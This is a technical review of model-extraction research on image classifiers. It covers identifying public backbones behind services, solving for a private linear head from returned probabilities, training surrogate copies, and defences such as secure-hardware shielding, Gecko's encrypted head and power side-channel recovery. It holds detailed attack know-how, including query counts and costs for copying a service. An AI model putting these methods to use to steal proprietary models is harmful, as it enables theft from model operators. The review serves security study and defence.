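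The method works without images from the target's task. Unrelated photographs worked as well as photographs of flowers and dogs, but starting from random noise reduced the number of correct results by 41 percent. Li and colleagues also compared 35 models from Android apps with a public MobileNetV2. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names clustered near the public one. This is weak evidence of shared weights, because a file name indicates at most the architecture and they did not know where the models came from.

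### Vision transformers, CLIP and large hubs

Many current public backbones are vision transformers. A well-known example is the image backbone of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of these, including a large CLIP transformer among six candidate backbones. The others were a MobileNetV3 and two checkpoints each of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They froze each backbone and trained separate heads for CIFAR-10, house numbers and Food-101 (a public collection of photographs of 101 dishes), which gave 18 services.

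Fu and colleagues assume that the investigator can query the candidates but can't download them. To match features, the investigator nudges an image in random directions, observes how the features change, and estimates which way to move. This takes a million queries to each candidate, at an estimated cost of about $100. The target receives far fewer, since each candidate has only 50 synthetic images, five for each of ten photographs. The candidate's score s is the share of the 50 that get the same label as their photograph, and

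z = (s − mean of all scores) / standard deviation of all scores

The method selects a candidate backbone if only that candidate has z above 1.7. It identified the backbone of 16 services and selected no candidate for the other two.

Some of these identifications have very little behind them. For the food service built on CLIP, one of the 50 CLIP images matched and none of the other candidates' images did. That gave a z of 2.04, the highest value possible with six candidates. If only one candidate has any matches at all, z is

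(n − 1) / √n

for n candidates, whether that candidate has one match or 50. On Food-101, three of the six correct answers relied on three or fewer matches.

The same weakness explains why the method wrongly named a candidate in one of six cases when Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with the right backbone removed from the candidate set. The scores show that this candidate also had a single match in 50. The other five cases are not very reassuring, because with five candidates z can't exceed 1.79, which is only just above the threshold of 1.7. With four candidates the limit is 1.5, so the method could never name a candidate. A minimum number of matches, like the 30 percent floor used by Chen and colleagues, would prevent identifications based on one image. It would also have rejected five of the six correct answers on Food-101, so an investigator who can download the candidates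 should use their weights to make more precise pairs.

Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that answers questions about pictures and uses a CLIP transformer as its backbone. All seven candidates were from the CLIP family, and one was a version of the correct backbone for smaller images. LLaVA itself rated how similar each synthetic image was to its photograph. The correct backbone averaged 0.73 and the next best 0.66, which was enough to identify it correctly. When the correct backbone was removed, the method identified none of the remaining candidates. This suggests that the method can distinguish related transformers, but the test covered only one target, and LLaVA's answers are much richer than a list of dish names.

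No published tests appear to cover DINO, Meta's family of vision transformers trained without labels, or a candidate set close to the size of a public hub. The experiments described here used at most seven public backbones at a time. The *UniReFP* experiments, published in November 2026, still used only convolutional networks. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes research on detecting fine-tuning relationships as relatively limited.

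Other recent work assumes access that customers don't have. *Neural Lineage* (2024) finds a fine-tuned model's parent among candidates by examining weights or features. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) provides related transformers for testing such methods. *StegGuard* (2023) recognises backbones trained without labels by reading hidden messages from their features, but a private head conceals those features.

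### How much the right backbone helps a copier

Chen and colleagues tested whether identifying the backbone makes a service easier to copy. Their targets were four CIFAR-10 classifiers with frozen backbones. For each target, they trained surrogates on four public backbones, including the target's, and one from scratch. They used CIFAR-100 images as queries and received only top-1 labels. From 10,000 queries onwards, surrogates with the target's backbone had the highest accuracy and fidelity, and most of this advantage remained when their heads differed in design from the target's.

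Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Food-101, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs to query a target with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows the surrogates' fidelity on food photographs.

| Surrogate | Trained on scores for all classes | Trained on top-1 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same ResNet-50 backbone | 76.4% | 54.7% |
| CLIP backbone | 24.1% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 2.5% | 3.7% |

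The comparison with CLIP is more informative than the comparison with the untrained network, because both public backbones already produce useful features. Neither study included a control surrogate like the one described earlier, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the shared backbone alone.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Returning only top-1 labels doesn't stop backbone fingerprinting, so Chen and colleagues tried two other defences on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The cheaper one crops every upload at random, keeping 85 percent of its area, and resizes the result, which disturbs the patterns in the synthetic images. The other, proposed by Bolun Wang and colleagues, retrains the whole network to reduce

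classification error − λ × distance from the public backbone's features

so that the network learns the task while its features move away from the public ones. The constant λ sets how strongly training favours distance. The table also covers an investigator who tries to get around the defences by matching features from earlier blocks, where the changes may be smaller. Guessing among the seven candidates would identify about three of the 21 targets.

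| Defence | Identified from last block | From second-last block | From third-last block | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 77.5% |
| Random cropping | 13 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 72.3% |
| Retraining | 7 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 79.1% |

Using earlier blocks did not help the investigator against either defence. Chen and colleagues left stronger responses, such as matching several layers at once, to future work. An investigator might also make pairs that still match under many different crops, or send each image several times and use the most common answer. The figure of 13 may therefore overstate the protection that cropping gives. Cropping also lowers the classifier's accuracy by 5.2 points, and if a customer uploads the same photograph twice, the classifier may identify it as two different dishes.

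Retraining protected the backbone better and also raised accuracy, probably because it also works as fine-tuning. But it takes more computing than training a head, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, more than many operators have. In the same study, classifiers with a frozen ResNet18 backbone averaged 95.0 percent accuracy on STL10, which has only 500 training pictures per class, and ordinary fine-tuning of the last two blocks reduced this to 86.4 percent. An operator who froze the backbone because labelled photographs were scarce could lose a similar amount of accuracy by retraining it.

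## Learning the private part from the service's answers

Suppose an investigator has established that the food service runs a public ResNet-50 with frozen weights, and has matched its preprocessing, so only the head is unknown. If the head is a single layer and the service returns all 101 probabilities, the investigator can calculate the head by solving equations, without training anything. If the service returns less, or the operator has fine-tuned the backbone, the usual approach is to train a surrogate on the service's answers.

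### Solving for the head

Softmax divides the exponential of every score by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking the logarithm of the ratio leaves

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · f + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The service's answer gives the left side of the equation, and the investigator computes the features f with the public backbone. The only unknowns are the difference between the two dishes' weights and the difference between their constants, and the equation is linear in both.

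With one feature and two dishes, two photographs are enough. A photograph with a feature value of 1 might get probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, whose log-ratio is 1, and another with a feature value of 3 might get 0.881 and 0.119, whose log-ratio is 2. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.5, the difference between the two dishes' weights, and an intercept of 0.5, the difference between their constants.

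The food service has 2,048 features, so comparing two dishes involves 2,049 unknowns. The investigator picks a reference dish, say ramen, and compares the other 100 with it. Each photograph then gives 100 equations, one per dish, and 2,049 photographs give as many equations as unknowns for every dish:

D = A⁻¹L

A has one row per photograph, containing its 2,048 features and a 1. L contains the log-ratios, and D contains the differences. The inverse exists only if the rows of A are independent, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others.

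The solution contains 100 × 2,049 = 204,900 numbers, while the head has 206,949. The missing 2,049 are the weights and constant for ramen, which no query can reveal. Setting them to zero shifts all 101 scores for a picture by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The copy therefore returns the same probabilities as the service for every picture, apart from rounding error.

The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not on the number of classes or training photographs. A ViT-Base backbone produces 768 features, so 769 photographs would be enough. The investigator has to work out less than one percent of the food classifier's 23.7 million parameters.

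In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used equation solving to copy models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial prediction services. Their simplest targets were logistic regressions, which have the same form as a two-class head except that the customer supplies the features directly. Copying one with d features took d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities were within a billionth of the targets'.

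For more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues treated the equations as non-linear and searched for the weights numerically, using as many queries as there were unknown parameters. Their largest target in the main tests, a digit classifier with 64 features and ten classes, took 650 queries. Log-ratios make the equations linear, so 65 would have been enough. They also copied a face classifier with 412,160 weights, about twice as many as the food service's head. After 41,216 queries, the typical error in the copy's probabilities was around 0.001. Each answer contained 40 probabilities, and 10,305 suitable queries would have determined the model by the log-ratio method, although the paper calls the system it solved under-determined.

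The replication works just as well if the service divides every score by a constant or rescales each feature before it reaches the head, because the log-ratios remain linear in f and the solved weights absorb the change.

Knowing the backbone keeps the problem simple, because an investigator can download its weights instead of recovering them from queries. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters, they needed 11,125 queries to reach 99.96 percent fidelity on test data, and their search could have settled on the wrong weights. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes exact methods for deeper networks whose weights are all unknown. These methods reconstruct each layer's weights without their signs, then determine the signs.

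### What breaks the exact solution

Rounding distorts the logarithms of small probabilities most. If the service rounds to four decimal places, the error of up to 0.00005 barely changes the logarithm of 0.5 but can change the logarithm of 0.001 by 0.05. A probability below 0.00005 is rounded to zero, which has no logarithm. For an easy photograph of ramen, the service may return zero for most of the other dishes.

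The investigator can compensate for rounding by choosing ambiguous photographs, sending more than 2,049 of them and finding the head that best fits all the rounded answers. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels. The models they attacked had at most ten classes, so rounding would probably matter more for a service with 101.

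Dependent features in the photographs can also turn small errors in the log-ratios into large errors in the weights. Suppose two features differ by only 0.01 in every photograph. An error of 0.001 in a log-ratio can then become an error of 0.1 in each of their weights, because the equations determine the sum of the two weights much more accurately than the split between them. This prevents recovery of the exact weights, but it is often harmless if the goal is only to reproduce the service's answers. As long as the two features also stay close together in customers' photographs, the wrong split hardly changes the scores. Fidelity can therefore be high on ordinary pictures but poor on unusual ones, where the two features may differ more.

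Shorter answers contain fewer equations. The table shows what each type of answer reveals about the food service's head.

| Answer | Information per photograph | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 probabilities | 100 equations | 2,049 |
| Top five, with probabilities | 4 equations | at least 51,225 |
| Top-1 label | 100 inequalities | no exact solution |

The middle figure, 204,900 divided by four, is a minimum because every dish has to appear in enough of the top-five results. A top-1 label shows only that the winning dish scored at least as high as each of the others. More labels rule out more of the possible heads, but they never narrow them to one or show the overall scale of the scores.

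Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still copy small models very closely using labels. They sent queries, trained a copy, chose new inputs the copy was least certain about, and repeated. With 100 queries per parameter, their copies of multiclass models matched the targets on more than 99.9 percent of test inputs. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most. At the same rate, copying the food service's head would take about 20.7 million queries. That is a crude extrapolation from models with a few hundred parameters, and a rival might settle for a less faithful copy.

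If the service fine-tuned its backbone, its log-ratios are linear in the features of that altered backbone, not in the public features that the investigator computes. The solved head is then wrong, but the error is easy to miss because 2,049 independent photographs always yield a solution that fits them perfectly, just as a straight line fits any two points. The investigator has to hold back extra photographs and check whether the solved head predicts the service's answers to them. If the errors are no larger than rounding would cause, the backbone was frozen and the preprocessing is right. Large errors could mean fine-tuning, a different checkpoint, the wrong crop or a head with more than one layer.

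The same answers can be used to test every candidate backbone, since the photographs don't depend on the candidate. For services that return full probabilities, this would be a stricter test than the fingerprinting methods described earlier, although it takes more queries than most of them when there are few candidates.

### Training a surrogate instead

Learned extraction doesn't need a linear head or an unchanged backbone. The copier collects images, sends them to the target and trains a surrogate to give the same answers, usually starting from public pretrained weights. If the target gives class k a probability of pₖ and the surrogate gives it qₖ, training reduces the cross-entropy

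−Σ pₖ ln qₖ

summed over the classes and averaged over the images. With top-1 labels, pₖ is 1 for the returned class and 0 for the rest. There is no equivalent of the d + 1 rule for this method. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that current theory cannot quantify the basic limits of extraction.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) gave the best-known demonstration on image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*. They had tried the 2016 approach and got results no better than chance, probably because it was designed for much simpler models. Their own method assumes that the copier knows neither the target's training images nor the meaning of its classes. The four targets and the main surrogates were all ResNet-34s that started from ImageNet weights. Each surrogate learned from the target's full probabilities. The surrogates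 in the last two columns of the table learned from 60,000 images picked at random from either ImageNet or OpenImages, a large set of Flickr photographs. For comparison, the column before them shows surrogates that learned from the target's answers to its own training images.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, target's training images | Surrogate, ImageNet | Surrogate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
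| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

With images from ImageNet or OpenImages, the surrogates recovered between 81 and 96 percent of the targets' accuracy. The bird result is the most striking, since only about one percent of the bird species are also ImageNet classes. The eye-disease result is weaker than it looks, because guessing among five equally common grades would be right 20 percent of the time. The ImageNet surrogate recovered 82 percent of the target's accuracy but only about 73 percent of its advantage over guessing.

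The equations for the frozen backbone help explain why irrelevant pictures work. A photograph of a teapot gives as valid an equation about the head as a photograph of a sparrow, because the probabilities depend on the features, whether or not any of the classes is correct. The targets in *Knockoff Nets* were fine-tuned, so the equations don't hold exactly, but full probabilities still show how the target responds to many combinations of features.

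Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing images adaptively, favouring categories on which the target was confident. This helped a great deal when the pool included the target's own training images, and the bird surrogate reached 68.3 percent accuracy with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. With unrelated pools, the reduction in queries was mostly small.

Less detailed answers did limited harm to surrogates in tests on the 256-object classifier. Surrogates kept about 99 percent of their full-output accuracy when probabilities were rounded to two decimal places, 96 percent when the service returned only the top five classes, and 76 to 84 percent when it returned only the top label. Rounding that would ruin the exact solution therefore barely affects a trained surrogate, which never has to take the logarithm of a tiny probability.

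The researchers also copied a commercial service that describes faces, with about $30 worth of queries. Their surrogates reached 76 to 82 percent of the service's performance. The test labels came from the service itself, with manual screening, so this figure reflects how closely the surrogates match the service more than how accurate they are.

### How general the result is

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked whether this attack was a real threat. They first reproduced it with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Their surrogates of five fine-tuned ResNet-34s recovered 75 to 97 percent of the targets' accuracy, and the surrogate of the eye-disease classifier again recovered the least. They then changed the conditions one group at a time.

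The attack did much worse when the target had not started from public weights. The table compares pretrained targets with small networks trained from scratch on the same tasks. Both surrogates in each row started from ImageNet weights.

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
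| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The VGG16 column shows that the surrogate doesn't need the target's architecture when both start from ImageNet weights. But comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the targets trained from scratch also had different architectures and a different training procedure. The small networks' responses to ImageNet photographs may simply have been hard to learn from.

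Surrogates lost much of their accuracy when targets with many classes returned only their top label. Accuracy fell from 68.5 to 41.9 percent for the 256-object surrogate and from 54.8 to 18.0 percent for the bird surrogate, but only from 92.4 to 91.6 percent for the traffic-sign surrogate. Atli and colleagues describe the loss as low or zero for their three targets with fewer than 50 classes. Their table, however, shows a fall from 71.1 to 53.6 percent for CIFAR-10, so the number of classes can't fully explain the loss. The food service has 101 classes, more than the traffic-sign classifier's 43 but fewer than the bird classifier has.

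The attack could fail entirely if the images were badly chosen. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with retina scans, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 3.9 to 41.9 percent. The ImageNet queries worked better, but few of them led the CIFAR-10 target to answer "deer" or "horse", and the surrogate was 11 and 17 points less accurate than the target on those classes, compared with two to seven points on the others.

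Querying with unrelated images also makes the copier easier to detect. Atli and colleagues used features from a public ResNet-101 to train a simple detector that distinguishes the operator's kind of image from ImageNet photographs. For the bird classifier, it caught 93 percent of the copier's queries and flagged 7 percent of honest ones. For traffic signs and retina scans, it caught 99 percent and flagged 1 percent of honest queries. It was useless for the 256-object classifier, whose normal inputs resemble ImageNet, because it caught only 63 percent of the copier's queries and flagged 44 percent of honest ones.

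Despite these results, Atli and colleagues conclude that a realistic copier can succeed. They argue that someone who knows what a service does can collect suitable unlabelled images, and that queries made with them look like ordinary use. A rival of the food service, for example, would send food photographs. They did not test this argument, but *Knockoff Nets* gives it some support. Its surrogates trained with the targets' own training images recovered 92 to 105 percent of the targets' accuracy, although a real copier would rarely have exactly the same images.

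*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) tested the role of pretraining by repeating the *Knockoff Nets* attack with surrogates that started from random weights. These surrogates performed much worse than pretrained ones, even when they had the target's architecture and were trained on the target's own training images. The paper interprets shared pretraining as prior knowledge of the target, which makes copying resemble ordinary fine-tuning. It also finds that a surrogate without shared pretraining needs many more queries to achieve comparable results.

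*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) varied the starting weights of both the surrogate and the target, and its results partly contradict the earlier finding about targets trained from scratch. Its pretrained ResNet surrogates scored well even against SimpleNet, which has a different architecture and was not pretrained. A surrogate trained from scratch did better against a target also trained from scratch than against a pretrained one, whose mistakes it reproduced less faithfully. Together, the studies suggest that pretraining the surrogate helps a lot against most targets, and that training a target from scratch does not reliably protect it.

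### Separating the target's contribution from pretraining

When a surrogate reaches 90 percent accuracy, much of that accuracy may come from public weights that the copier could have used without sending a query. Accuracy alone therefore does not measure how much the surrogate learned from the target. Separating the two contributions requires four models with the same architecture, trained on the same images where possible.

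| Starting weights | Trained on the target's answers | Trained on labels from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Public pretrained | A | B |
| Random | C | D |

The difference between A and B measures what access to the target adds for someone who already has the public weights. The difference between A and C measures what pretraining adds for someone who already has the target's answers. If A, B and C reach 90, 84 and 40 percent fidelity, the answers add 6 points and pretraining adds 50. These figures are not shares of the 90, because each depends on what the copier already has. Model D shows how much an untrained network learns from the task alone.

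Most of the evidence concerns the left-hand column. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* compares A with C, as does the copying test by Chen and colleagues, in which surrogates built on the right public backbone beat surrogates trained from scratch. The ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to a comparison of A with B, and access to the target added only 0.7 points. That target had learned a standard public task with good, freely available labels, so the gain could be much larger for a private service with unusual classes.

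Model B is difficult to train in a *Knockoff Nets* experiment, because a photograph of a teapot has no correct bird label. One solution is to label the same queries with a second classifier, trained independently for the same task. If a surrogate of the second classifier agrees with the target on 85 percent of bird photographs and a surrogate of the target agrees on 90 percent, only five points of the agreement are specific to the target. The second classifier should start from the same public checkpoint as the target. Otherwise the difference would include similarities that come from the checkpoint rather than the target's private training.

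For accuracy alone, the targets in *Knockoff Nets* can serve as a version of model B. The bird target was a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights, trained on about 6,000 labelled photographs, and it reached 76.5 percent. The surrogate started from the same kind of weights and reached 68.0 percent after 60,000 queries. A rival who already had the 6,000 labelled photographs would have gained no accuracy by copying the target. The target's answers were a substitute for those labels. At the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote, $1 to $2 per thousand queries, 60,000 answers would cost $60 to $120, which is probably much less than paying experts to identify thousands of birds.

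Public pretraining can also give a surrogate information about the test. *Attackers Can Do Better* points to an earlier experiment in which the surrogate's weights had been pretrained partly on the target's training data. Such a surrogate would look like a successful copy even if it had learned little from the target's answers. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking the copier's images for unintended overlap with the target's training and test data. It makes sense to check the pretraining images too, but newer public models often come without a full list of them.

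### Newer surrogates and generated images

Copiers can now start from stronger models than the ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) studies targets and copiers that use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It assumes an informed copier who downloads an open pretrained model and fine-tunes it on the target's labels, using a limited number of queries. This is more realistic than the common assumption that the copier has the target's architecture.

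A stronger backbone doesn't guarantee a more faithful copy. In the Food-101 experiment by Fu and colleagues, a surrogate built on CLIP was far less faithful to the ResNet-50 target than one built on the target's own backbone. The queries were ImageNet photographs, and using food photographs instead might have narrowed the gap. The result is consistent with the fact that a linear head on CLIP features can't in general reproduce a linear head on ResNet features.

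CLIP also makes model B much easier to build. Because it was trained to match pictures with captions, it can sort food photographs by comparing them with the 101 dish names, without any labelled photographs or queries. A surrogate of the food service that is less accurate than CLIP gives its owner no useful gain in accuracy, though it may still reproduce the service's particular mistakes better. Experiments on copying such a service should report CLIP's result as the score at zero queries.

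The copier also needs suitable query images, which image generators can supply. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses diffusion models, which produce realistic pictures by gradually removing noise, to create images for querying a classifier and training a surrogate. Earlier attacks used older kinds of generator. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks with artificial images usually need millions of queries, often more than 100 for every image in the target's training set, while most attacks with real photographs use at most one query per training image.

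*DiMEx* (2026) tries to reduce that cost with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. It searches the generator's compressed representation, which has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers per picture, rather than all possible pixel values. Its optimisation method explores a smaller random slice of that representation. The targets are ResNet-34s that were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and return only top-1 labels. The surrogates are smaller ResNet-18s. This setup is similar to copying a fine-tuned food-recognition service that gives only the dish's name.

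Stable Diffusion can also draw ramen from the prompt "ramen", which then labels the picture without a query to the target. Comparing a surrogate trained on these labels with one trained on the target's answers to the same pictures would show how much the target adds to what the generator already contains.

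## What must stay secret when the backbone is public

Keeping only the head secret may not be enough to protect the food service. The company's contribution may not all be in the head, some heads are much easier to copy than others, and a rival can learn from the service's answers even if the head is perfectly hidden. The operator might still argue that the backbone needs no protection because anyone can download it and everything the company added is in the head. Protecting only the head is also attractive because secure hardware and encryption slow a network down a great deal, and the head is less than one percent of the model.

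### Shielding part of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning puts private information in the backbone as well as the head. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an operator shields only part of such a model. They studied phones and other devices with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that the device's owner can't read. Running a whole network there can make it about 50 times slower, so several research groups had proposed shielding only part of the network and running the rest on the ordinary graphics processor.

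The researchers fine-tuned public checkpoints, applied five of these schemes and tried to copy the protected models. For each copy, they downloaded a public network with the same architecture, replaced its weights with any that the scheme exposed, and left the rest at their public values. They then trained the network on the target's top-1 labels. The number of queries was under 1 percent of the number of training pictures, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows averages over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

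| What the secure hardware shields | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| Largest 1 percent of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| Random 20 percent of layers | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
| Non-linear layers, with other weights scrambled | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
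| Everything | 15.4% | 1 |

The ratios are high partly because a copier with so few queries gets very little from a fully shielded model. Even so, every partial scheme in the ResNet18 example left the copier with at least 85 percent of the accuracy of an unprotected model. Scrambling did particularly badly because the copier can use the public checkpoint to work out how the operator scrambled the weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95 percent of the weights this way.

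Shielding more layers helps, but it soon removes the benefit of shielding only part of the model. The four adjustable schemes had to shield an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation to reduce the surrogate's accuracy to its level under full shielding. The amount also varied unpredictably between datasets, so an operator would have to attack each new model to find out how much to shield.

Wei and colleagues, who designed the encrypted system Gecko, found similar evidence. They hid a subset of important neurons in the first two layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and exposed the other weights. The exposed weights could not classify pictures accurately by themselves, but at 5,000 queries they made the surrogate 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than it was under full protection.

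### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the model before any private training. Their system, TEESlice, starts with a frozen public ResNet18 and adds small private "slices", each of which takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a later one. The operator trains only the slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of an ordinary model's. The secure hardware runs the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, and the graphics processor runs the rest.

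TEESlice kept an average of 4.95 percent of the computation inside the secure hardware and processed pictures 18 times as fast as a fully shielded network. Surrogates of TEESlice models were about as accurate as surrogates of fully shielded models, even when the copier could send 30,000 queries. Honest users lost little accuracy on average, but the loss varied. For example, a ResNet18 scored 79.9 percent on CIFAR-100, and its TEESlice version scored 76.8 percent.

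Because the slices feed private information back into the backbone, the values passing through the public layers also need protection. The secure hardware adds a random mask r to a layer's input h before sending it to the graphics processor. The layer g is linear, so the hardware can remove the mask afterwards:

g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r)

Someone has to compute g(r) in advance, which takes as much work as computing the layer. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examine systems for language models that save this work by storing a few masks and mixing them in random proportions. With ten stored masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space, however large the layer is. An observer who collects enough masked values can identify that space and remove the masks' effect. They recovered the secrets of one layer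 of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, without breaking into the secure hardware. TEESlice isn't among the systems they compare, but it would need a fresh mask for every picture to avoid the same weakness.

### Why some private heads are easier to copy

Gecko also uses a frozen public backbone. The customer runs it on their own computer and sends the operator only the encrypted features, so the operator never sees the picture. The operator's server keeps the head hidden from the customer and applies it using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. It then returns scores that only the customer can decrypt.

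Wei and colleagues worry about a "feature-space shortcut". By its last layer, a backbone has discarded most of the picture and kept what is useful for telling objects apart. A head that uses only these final features has a fairly simple job, which a copier can learn quickly. Gecko therefore gives the head features from 52 points in a ResNet50v2, from the earliest layers to the last. A fixed, public random projection compresses each set to 2,000 numbers, for a total of 104,000. The private head multiplies each set by a separate trained weight so that sets with large values don't dominate the others.

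The main test used Caltech101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The copier sent 6,400 ImageNet photographs to each target and trained a surrogate on the probabilities that target returned.

| Target | What the copier trains | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head on final features | Whole surrogate | 94.54% | 93.11% |
| Gecko | Whole surrogate | 95.48% | 85.71% |
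| Gecko | Everything after the public backbone | 95.48% | 83.38% |
| Gecko | Head only | 95.48% | 55.81% |

The ordinary target's surrogate reached 98 percent of the target's accuracy, while Gecko's best surrogate reached 90 percent of Gecko's. Gecko makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, and Wei and colleagues describe the 85.71 percent as a substantial risk. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the targets' mistakes the surrogates reproduced. It also lacks a control surrogate trained on labels from another source.

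A separate test on CIFAR-10 isolates the shortcut better. Wei and colleagues built one target on about 100,000 numbers from the backbone's final features and another on about as many from all levels. With 200 to 5,000 queries, the surrogate of the final-feature target was 19 to 27 points more accurate than the surrogate of the all-level target. Since the two heads were about the same size, the difference probably comes from the kind of features they use.

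Gecko's designers present this shortcut as a risk of running the backbone outside the protected area, but hiding the backbone would not remove the risk. A rival who has identified the food service's ResNet-50 can compute its final features even if the operator runs the whole model on its own server. The claim that a public backbone needs no protection therefore holds in these tests, but the operator must choose carefully which of the backbone's features the head will use.

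### What Gecko does not rule out

The last row of the table may give a false sense of security. The copier who trains only the head did worst, even though having the exact public features should be a strong advantage. One likely reason is that the copier made too few queries. Gecko's head has a single layer in these experiments, so the equations for solving a head apply to it. With 101 classes, the head has about 10.4 million unknown numbers, but 6,400 photographs give only 640,000 equations.

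In principle, 104,001 independent photographs would be enough to determine the head, compared with 2,049 for an ordinary head on ResNet-50's final features. That is about 51 times as many, but at $1 to $2 per thousand queries it would cost only $104 to $208. Nobody appears to have tried this on Gecko. Many of its features may be nearly redundant, which would magnify small errors in the answers, so the number needed in practice could be much higher. The tests used only a few thousand queries, so they don't show that the head is safe from someone who sends many more.

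The theory behind Gecko doesn't settle the question either. Wei and colleagues prove that seeing the public part leaves an outsider exactly as uncertain about the classifier as before, provided that the public part contains nothing derived from the private task and the features preserve all the information in the picture. The proof also assumes, without deriving it, that lossless features leave as much uncertainty about the private head as there was about the original classifier. Uncertainty measures how much there is to learn, not how many queries it takes to learn it. In practice, the 104,000 features for Caltech101 preserved an estimated 73 percent of the information in a reference encoding. More than quadrupling their number raised this to 97 percent but took more time and data.

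Gecko's security tests also assume that customers follow the protocol and submit features computed from real pictures. A dishonest customer could encrypt an invented list in which one feature is 1 and the rest are 0. Subtracting the answer to a list of zeros would then give the customer that feature's weight for each class, apart from a shared constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Because the list is encrypted, the server can't easily tell that no photograph would produce it. The operator also can't check encrypted queries for signs of copying, but can still count them.

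The reason to accept these limits is speed. Gecko classified a CIFAR-10 picture in 0.99 seconds, while two earlier systems that protect a complete ResNet-50 took 145 and 188 seconds.

### Reading weights from power use

Someone who has the device can try to measure the head's weights physically. A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it handles, and cryptographers have long used this to recover secret keys. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the same approach can recover every layer of a trained image classifier.

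A network layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products one at a time to a running sum. In the power model that worked best, power use depends on how many bits change when the processor replaces one sum with the next. For each weight, the attacker lists the possible values, predicts the bit changes each would cause for thousands of known pictures, and picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. The attacker then uses the recovered weights to calculate the next sum and repeats the process for the next weight.

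The researchers simulated an ideal attacker who knows the architecture and measures without noise. A trace is the record of power use for one picture.

| Target | Layers to recover | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 8 | 5,000 | Same accuracy as target |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 | Same accuracy as target |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 200,000 | Not fully recovered |

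Matching the target's accuracy is much easier than finding its exact weights. Even 150,000 traces left errors in the small network's weights, because rounding hides the differences between neighbouring values. In the 16-bit format the study used, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of 0.003 or 0.0031 leaves it at 8, so measuring the sum doesn't reveal which product was added. Weights in deeper layers are also harder to recover because the inputs to those layers vary less from picture to picture. The number of traces needed grew roughly exponentially with depth.

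Realistic noise made the attack far weaker. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise level from an earlier experiment on a real device, then simulated 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0, another public network. They recovered 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights and 1.74 percent of the second's.

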